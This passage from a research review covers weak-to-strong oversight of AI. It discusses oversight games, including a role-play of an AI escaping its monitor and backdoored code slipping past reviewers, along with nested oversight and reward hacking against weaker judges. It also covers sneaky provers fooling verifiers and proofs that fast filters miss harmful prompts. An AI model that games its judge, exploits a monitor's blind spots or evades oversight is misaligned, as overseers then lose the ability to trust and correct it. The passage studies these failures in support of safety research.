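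Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as in the jailbreak study, with a slope fixed by convention.

Each model has a general rating and, for each game, one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability g in three stages:

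- below a threshold g₁, the model can't play and its game rating stays at a minimum;
- between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, its game rating rises by α points for every point of general ability;
- above g₂, it plays as well as the game allows and further ability adds nothing.

They first checked this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the results showed all three stages.

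The slope α determines how much a general gap matters. Suppose an overseer and its opponent would be evenly matched at equal general ability, but the opponent is 400 general points stronger. If the opponent's slope is 1, it gains 400 points in the game and the overseer wins 9% of the time. If the slope is 0.25, the opponent gains 100 points and the overseer wins 36%. If the slope is 0, the gap makes no difference at all. (These slopes are invented.)

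### Why the four games differ

The last column of the table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the most capable model is 400 general points above the first overseer. This estimate assumes that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, as explained below.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
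|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and the overseer acts as judge and picks one. The debaters are equally matched in that one of them always defends the truth, so extra skill at arguing largely cancels out. But a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, a floor the other three games don't have, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight.

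In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion and voting. Greater capability helped the villagers more than it helped the enemy. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome. More capable models were hardly any better at escaping, perhaps because they all tried similar strategies. The narrator's habits may also have affected the results, since the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The game is also a role-play, which is very different from a real escape.

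Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to monitoring. One model hides a fault in a working program and another reviews the code. More capable models won more often, but only because they more often produced an altered program that still worked. Among working programs, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. Greater ability therefore helped with one of the three conditions for a dangerous blind spot, producing a usable input, but didn't noticeably help with another, locating what the reviewer would miss.

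The rules of this game inflate the scores of suspicious reviewers, since one that flagged every program would always win. Elo ratings also hide blind spots, because they rate each reviewer's skill with a single number. All but three of the reviewers missed the same altered program, so at least some of their blind spots overlapped.

The 400-point estimates are extrapolations, because the 14 models in the study span only 274 points of general ability, from 1103 to 1377. In the Backdoor Code tests, even the strongest models didn't win clearly more than half the time against the weakest reviewers, so the 10% figure must come largely from extending the fitted lines to untested models.

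### Nested oversight

A developer may be able to bridge a wide capability gap in several smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the most capable model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In the simplest case analysed by Engels and colleagues, game skill rises one for one with general ability on both sides. Let D be the total general gap, n the number of steps, and L the overseer's lead in the game when both players have equal general ability. The chance of success is then

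P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − L) / 400))]ⁿ

Adding steps makes each one easier because the gap per step, D/n, shrinks, but it also adds chances to fail. The table shows both effects for a total gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | Overseer leads by 400 points at equal ability | No lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Nesting helps a great deal when the game favours the overseer, though even then the best result here is a one-in-three chance of success. It does harm when the game doesn't favour the overseer, so before building such a chain, a developer would need to know that its monitors can reliably catch models as capable as themselves.

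The formula also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that errors could compound from one step to the next. Each model in the chain would probably come from the same developer as the one above it and resemble it closely, and the studies of shared errors suggest that a blind spot could therefore pass up the whole chain. A model approved because of a blind spot would also go on to approve others, which the formula doesn't account for.

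### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either set of experiments in full on models from 2026, but several have tested parts of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that the most capable attacker did best against every target. The most capable target resisted nearly all weaker attackers, but some otherwise capable open models resisted very little.

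Debate has had the most follow-up research. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's solutions to coding or logic problems. In their version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

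The general capability gap didn't predict which of the five pairs would benefit. In one pair that benefited, the stronger model solved 74% of the problems and the judge 65%. In one that didn't, the gap was wider, at 65% and 52%. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result shows that a capability gap can help a monitor if some of the extra capability is used to assist it, which requires a critic that is honestly trying to help.

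Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the weaker models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the humans did. Even so, the upward trend for judges in the 2025 study doesn't guarantee that a particular weak judge will benefit from hearing stronger models argue.

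### From persuasion and games to monitors

The jailbreak study measures whether a target does what an attacker asks, and the oversight study measures who wins a contest. A monitor usually doesn't reply to the model it watches, so that model has less opportunity to persuade it gradually.

Repeated attempts account for much of the success in the jailbreak study. An attacker had up to 25 tries at each request and needed only one to work. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a 69% success rate over 25 tries would mean a chance of less than 5% per try. Some requests are easier than others, so the true average for a single try is probably higher, but it could still be far below 69%. An agent whose monitor flags its first failed attempt may not get another. The published curves are therefore more relevant to a monitor that gives feedback and allows retries than to one that reads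 the record afterwards and reports to a person.

It is also unclear how far general ability determines a monitor's skill. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, as monitors looking for leaks of one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. More capable models did not do reliably better (rank correlation 0.15), though with only nine models, the test could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

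When Xu told the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from instructions that left out this check, which a developer can add without using a stronger model. However, the test did not include a model trying to evade the monitors. Such a model could try something else if it had learned which checks the monitors were told to make.

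Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, also separate detection from general ability. They reduced Mafia to a contest between an enemy, a detective who knows who the enemy is, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. Across 14,000 games between ten models, the enemy's chance of winning p closely followed

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where m is the enemy's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. The villager's skill multiplies the gap between the other two. If v is near zero, the outcome is a coin toss however good the detective is.

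Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager and made the right choice 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model overall, did so 50.6% of the time, which was worse than two models with seven and eight billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, where performance rose steadily with capability, but their villagers also had to question one another and build a case over several rounds, which may depend more on general ability. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes the game more like monitoring by having a model that takes no part read the transcript and name the enemy. It cites earlier work in which such a reader did significantly better than chance on games between people.

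A curve for monitors would need a different experiment. A tester would hold one monitor and its false-alarm rate fixed, have models of increasing ability attempt the same harmful tasks, and separately record how often each model completes the task and how often the monitor misses the completed ones. If only the completion rate rose, as in Backdoor Code, stronger models would be more dangerous without being any better at finding the monitor's blind spots. The tester would then repeat the experiment with a fixed monitored model and progressively weaker monitors, since the jailbreak results suggest that widening the gap this way can have a very different effect. Both versions should limit each model to one attempt at first, so that it can't learn from the monitor's verdicts.

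## What happens when a model is trained against a weaker judge?

Training gives a model many more attempts than an agent gets during ordinary work. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Where no program can check the answers, a judge model often supplies the rewards, and it may be cheaper or older than the policy. The judge can give tens of thousands of verdicts in a single run. Each time it accepts an answer it should have rejected, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write similar ones.

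### How training reaches a judge's errors

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes without knowing that the judge makes them. Several of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question. The algorithm makes answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely, and those that earn less than the average less likely. Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge accepts one because it sounds confident. The algorithm reinforces whatever set that answer apart, including its confident tone. The policy's next answers sound a little more confident, so the judge accepts more of them, which reinforces the tone further.

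Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two quantities: p, the share of answers that the judge accepts, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, the share of answers the judge accepts, but the reward doesn't depend on q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In a made-up example, suppose p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%. The average reward improves, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%. Accepted errors can also reinforce themselves, because they influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

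### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a weaker judge before its answers get worse. The judges were reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to score new ones. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as the true one, rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

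The simplest way to optimise is to have the policy write many answers and keep the one the reward model likes best. For this method, the true score followed

R = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by the time d reaches 5 the whole gain has gone.

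Larger reward models allowed higher true scores, but the size of the policy mattered much less. With the reward model held at 12 million parameters, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in the gap between policy and judge. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster, but the true score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, and both inflated the reward model's score by almost the same amount. They tested only these two policies.

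More training data improves a reward model's usefulness only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. They derived this from a simplified model of choosing among random options, then confirmed it using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human raters. Collecting more comparisons lets a developer move the policy only slightly further from its starting point.

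### Which error does the policy exploit first?

A judge may have many blind spots, and the policy will not exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which comes first with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the policy produces a flawed pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of false acceptances in that step. The table shows a made-up example with 256 answers per step.

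| Flawed pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-acceptance rate | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Rare | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the common pattern first, because training rewards it more than twice as often as the rare one. A developer who looked only at the judge would worry more about the rare pattern.

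Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved maths problems. Seven judges compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers studied 14 known kinds of answer that contain no mathematical work but still pass some judges. The policy almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts.

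The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern it exploited in all 12, while the judge's false-acceptance rate alone predicted it in six and the policy's habits alone in two. In five of the 12, the first pattern exploited was neither the one the judge accepted most readily nor the one the policy produced most often. Six more runs used only two patterns each, in smaller amounts, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler predictors. The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

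Fixing one flaw gave little protection. The researchers used a rule to block one pattern in four runs, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern exploited. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often became dominant later, once the first appeared in most of the policy's answers and no longer earned an above-average reward.

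All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer has a weight of 2.5 if the judge accepts only one answer in eight, but 0.5 if it accepts six. A false acceptance therefore changes the policy most where correct answers are scarce. This is awkward for oversight because developers most want a judge's help on hard problems.

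Neither a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers nor its size reliably predicted whether a policy would exploit it in training. Policies exploited the more accurate of two closely related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one of three. A specialised judge with 0.5 billion parameters, a third the size of the policy, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A general-purpose judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one of the patterns on about 85% of problems.

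These results come from one small policy and a fixed list of patterns, and a larger policy might produce flawed answers that are not on any such list. The unmodified policy never exploited its judge in 300 steps, so the experiments are better evidence of which flaw appears first than of how often exploitation would happen in practice.

### Random errors and generous ones

Whether a judge's errors are random also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several deliberately flawed judges. The model had to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked an action by naming the facts that decided it. A program also computed the exact true reward for every answer.

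One flawed judge checked only whether the facts named were enough to settle the decision, so it never penalised irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight facts where three decided the matter. The judge's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. The size of the damage varied across ten repeats, but the true score ended below that of the exact-reward run in all of them. A judge with random errors weakened the training signal, but the policy did not learn to exploit its errors.

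A developer can test a judge before training a model against it. Arunkumar and colleagues had each judge score prepared answers of known quality, then recorded how often it preferred the worse of two answers and whether it tended to score too generously. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of failure would follow in training. But the test requires true scores, which a developer who needs a judge usually lacks.

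### Does the gap matter, or only the judge?

Researchers disagree about whether exploitation depends on the gap in ability between the policy (the model being trained) and the judge, or only on how good the judge is. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

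The judge's verdicts then became steadily less reliable. The reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the policy's answers contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it gave a verdict, the policy exploited it faster.

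That last result fits both explanations, because weakening a judge both makes it worse and widens the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate them by pairing two policies, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, with judges of different sizes and families. The judges saw a school maths problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-acceptance rate, divided by the largest rise possible. If a judge went from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60%, the depth would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

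Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, exploitation was shallower when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (rank correlation −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. Wang had also chosen pairs of combinations in advance for which the two explanations made different predictions. This is one of them:

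| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's lead over the policy | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Judge's AUROC before training | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Steps until the depth reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Depth late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

A judge's lead is the logit of its AUROC minus the logit of the policy's accuracy. The judge with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner than the other, so the size of the lead did not determine how quickly the judges failed.

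Wang's study is seriously limited as evidence about weak oversight because nearly all its judges were at least as large as the policy. The only smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, was paired with the larger policy and was about as good at the maths. The policy exploited this judge almost completely, but it did the same to a judge of its own size, so any effect of the size gap would have been hard to see. All the models were small, the judges gave a verdict without reasoning, and with only 12 combinations Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

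Experiments that change the policy and keep the judge the same are a more direct test. One comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from studies described above.

| Study | Policies compared | Judge | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Reward model, 12M | About the same overoptimisation |
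| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B, 14B and 32B | GPT-4o mini | About the same rise in wrongly rewarded points |
| Wang | 0.5B and 1.5B | Qwen, 3B and 7B | Mixed: sooner with one judge, later with the other, and dependent on the threshold |

None of these comparisons clearly shows that a wider gap makes results worse. That favours the view that the judge's quality matters most, at least for policies that differ in size by a factor of five or less. There could still be a threshold beyond which a policy becomes much better at exploiting its judge. Wang cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour.

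The two explanations also overlap. In Wang's data, all four judges that assessed both policies were worse at sorting the larger policy's answers. The 3B judge's AUROC, for example, was 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's. A judge's performance therefore depends partly on which policy's answers it assesses, and a much stronger policy could reduce that performance further by making mistakes that are harder to spot. A developer should test a judge on answers from the policy it will be used to train, and test it again as that policy improves.

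### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also show how much a better judge helps on open-ended questions. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the points a good answer should make. A judge marked each point as met or not. At regular intervals, the researchers asked three frontier models from different companies whether the answer really made the points the judge had newly credited since the last check. A credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

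| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before the policy was trained, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical points and 20% of the scientific ones. A judge's initial error rate can therefore badly understate how much of what the policy learns will be wrong.

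Both judges wrongly credited a point when the answer covered only part of it, merely implied it, or mentioned something similar. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This resembles the shared errors found among models in general, and it suggests that replacing a judge with a stronger one reduces the number of errors but leaves the same kinds.

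The strong judge also could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they compared them without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judge had mostly applied its instructions correctly, so a better judge would not have fixed this.

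### Learning to predict the evaluator

A policy that starts exploiting an evaluator by chance may later become able to recognize and explain the exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied this in policies trained with rewards to write programs. The evaluator was a set of automatic tests with three known flaws, not a model. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why they would accept a wrong one. Two other models scored the replies.

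In the main experiment, which used a policy with 14 billion parameters, these abilities appeared in order:

| Ability or behaviour | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution can pass | 103 |
| Exploiting the tests in at least a quarter of answers | 164 |

At step 40, the policy's reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. So early exploitation can be an honest mistake that happens to earn reward, while later exploitation may involve knowledge of exactly where the evaluator fails.

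This knowledge helped to predict exploitation. Some versions of the policy scored highly on all three questions while exploiting the tests in fewer than 5% of answers. Twenty steps later, their exploitation rate averaged 37%. When the researchers switched a policy that was already exploiting the tests to a correct reward, its exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its scores on the questions hardly changed. After they brought the flawed tests back, it was exploiting them regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they repaired two of the three flaws, the policy moved to the third, and its explanations of that flaw improved before its behaviour changed.

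The most worrying possibility for a developer is that a policy trained against a judge could later be monitored by the same model or a close relative. The policy might then predict what the monitor would miss, even if it could not have done so without that training. Small models could not forecast a judge's grades when Ashley and colleagues simply asked them to. Beigi and colleagues did not test this possibility, and a fixed set of tests with three flaws is much easier to learn than a language model's judgement, which varies with wording and context. The scores may forecast exploitation partly because both rise with training, although they still predicted later exploitation among versions of the policy with similar current rates of exploitation.

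Wang found some evidence that what a policy learns from one judge also works on another. Wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges also partly fooled a Llama judge from a different model family, but those that had fooled the weakest judge hardly fooled it. Changing the judge after training therefore works better as a safeguard in some cases than in others. A developer can check by having the new judge score the wrong answers that the old one accepted.

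### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine from the training record alone whether a policy is exploiting its judge. The record contains the answers, the verdicts and the policy's changing parameters. The same judge could be used in two situations, one where every answer it accepts is correct and another where some are wrong. If it gives the same verdicts in both, the policy trains in the same way and leaves the same record. An alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in both situations.

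The proof concerns only guarantees, so useful warning signs may still exist. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same policy was to write them without it. This likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of when the three frontier models rated the policy highest. With the weak judge, it stopped rising while the training reward kept climbing. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but Moya's result means it could fail without warning for a different judge.

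Correctly labeling even some of the accepted answers removes the ambiguity. Moya and colleagues used such labels to adjust each training step so that accepted errors became less likely and correct answers more likely. In tests that included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. People or a stronger model could supply the labels. They would need to check only a sample, so this may be practical even where judging every answer is not.

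### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues helped the weak judge instead of labelling answers. Their debate training uses a second copy of the stronger model as a critic, as Elasky and colleagues' tests do, but also rewards the critic. If the solution's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing errors the judge would have missed.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then held steady. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy later declines is risky even if its peak is high. When the researchers weakened the judge, one critique was no longer enough, but letting the first copy reply to the critique recovered nearly all of the lost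 accuracy.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Against the weakened judge, critics still learned to win by inventing quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

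### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to retrain the judge on the answers that fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, in two roles on school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small judge (the "verifier"), and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so.

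In each round, the researchers first train a new judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Then they train a new prover against that judge. Tricks that worked in one round become training examples in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. The aim is a judge that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could produce (soundness), though real models only approximate both properties.

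The sneaky prover needed more and more training to succeed as the rounds went on, and larger judges were harder to fool. When the judge had about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, separate sneaky provers found no successful trick within 8,000 training steps in any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, some succeeded until the fourth round of retraining. This is strong evidence that a judge far weaker than the prover is not necessarily easy to exploit. But the attacks were limited, and the researchers do not claim that the judges would resist every prover.

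The method failed when the judge had either a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute or the same amount. In the first case, the judge was too weak for training to be stable. In the second, it did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a judge that resembles it. That would fit the prediction studies, in which copies and close relatives of a model tended to predict it best.

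As the rounds of the game went on, human contractors who had 45 seconds to check a solution became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The errors that remained after several rounds were therefore harder for both people and the small judge to spot. If a developer retrains a monitor in this way, the cases that still get past it may be ones that a human reviewer is also likely to miss.

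The helpful prover wrote clear solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by splitting the work between two models. They first train a solver purely for correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small judge can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator argues for a wrong answer instead.

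The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the judge in the second round than in the first. But the models were small and old (a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge), and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also repeats the solver's mistakes because it keeps the solver's answer, so the researchers penalise it for being convincing when the solver is wrong, which requires them to know the correct answer.

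Both versions of the game depend on such answers throughout training. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a large set of actions that developers already know to be harmful or harmless. Developers can build such a set for harms they have thought of, but a judge trained on it may still be bad at catching other harms.

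## Are there blind spots that no weaker monitor can close?

Retraining a judge on the answers that fool it closes some of its blind spots. Whether a weak monitor could ever close all of them is partly a question for complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A 2025 theorem implies that some monitors can't. But mathematicians have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can sometimes judge work it could never do itself, with almost no risk of error. These results don't conflict, because they concern different ways of setting up a monitor.

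### The filtering theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are monitors that read a prompt before the model does and either block it or pass it on. It proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. On those prompts, any such filter would have an AUROC close to 0.5. A filter that flagged 5% of innocent prompts would catch only about 5% of the harmful ones, and moving the threshold wouldn't help.

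The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, because the solver must do a long series of steps one after another. Using more computers at once doesn't speed this up much. The best-known candidate, from 1996, is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. There is no known way to skip ahead without that large number's prime factors, but this hasn't been proved impossible.

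Assumptions like this can fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would also break the 1996 puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but the proof for filters uses the 1996 puzzle, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to others. If the 1996 puzzle were broken, the theorem would be unproven, though it might still be true.

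### Some models or every model?

The theorem establishes that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which every sufficiently fast filter fails. The model and the harmful source can depend on the innocent source, but not on the filter.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For every fast filter, some model has harmful prompts that the filter can't detect | True under the assumption, but weaker than the theorem |
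| Some model has harmful prompts that no fast filter can detect | The theorem |
| Every model has harmful prompts that no fast filter can detect | Not proved |

Because the filter comes last in this order, its designer could know everything about the model and still fail. The filter would still have too little time. Replacing it with another fast filter, or combining a few dozen of them, would not help.

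It is less clear how much faster the filter must be. The theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model can run and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t were a million and ε were 0.5, t^ε would be a thousand. The theorem describes what happens as the puzzles get larger, so it gives no exact cut-off for a real system. It may well not cover a monitor that uses a tenth as much compute as the monitored model.

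The theorem doesn't show that ordinary models have this property. Ball, Gluch and colleagues designed the model used in their proof, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that security flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. Such cases are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they aren't evidence that normal training produces such models. The designed model also behaves like an ordinary one on almost all innocent prompts, so everyday testing probably wouldn't expose it.

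Someone who knows how the designed model works can write such prompts quickly. But the theorem doesn't establish that they exist for an ordinary model, so it can't show how hard they would be to find.

The theorem also applies only to filters that see nothing but the prompt. A monitor that reads the model's actions can see how the model responded, and one that reads its internal activity may be able to use the results of a long calculation without repeating it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's internals, so their work supports building monitors that have this access.

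They also prove versions of the result in which the model cooperates with whoever writes the harmful prompts. These versions need weaker assumptions and rule out every polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such a filter could be slower than the model and still fail, so a developer worried about a scheming model should not expect a larger prompt filter to guarantee that harmful prompts are caught.

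### What the paper proves about outputs

The paper's theorem on output filters is closer to the situation in this report, because a monitor usually reads what a model produces. For every model whose outputs vary enough, there are a second model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

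However, the proof uses a specially built measure of harm as well as a specially built model. In the main version, deciding whether an output is harmful could take exponential time, and neither the model nor the filter can look up the answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem therefore has little bearing on monitors that check for deleted files or leaked passwords. It is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as the paper's example of a cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

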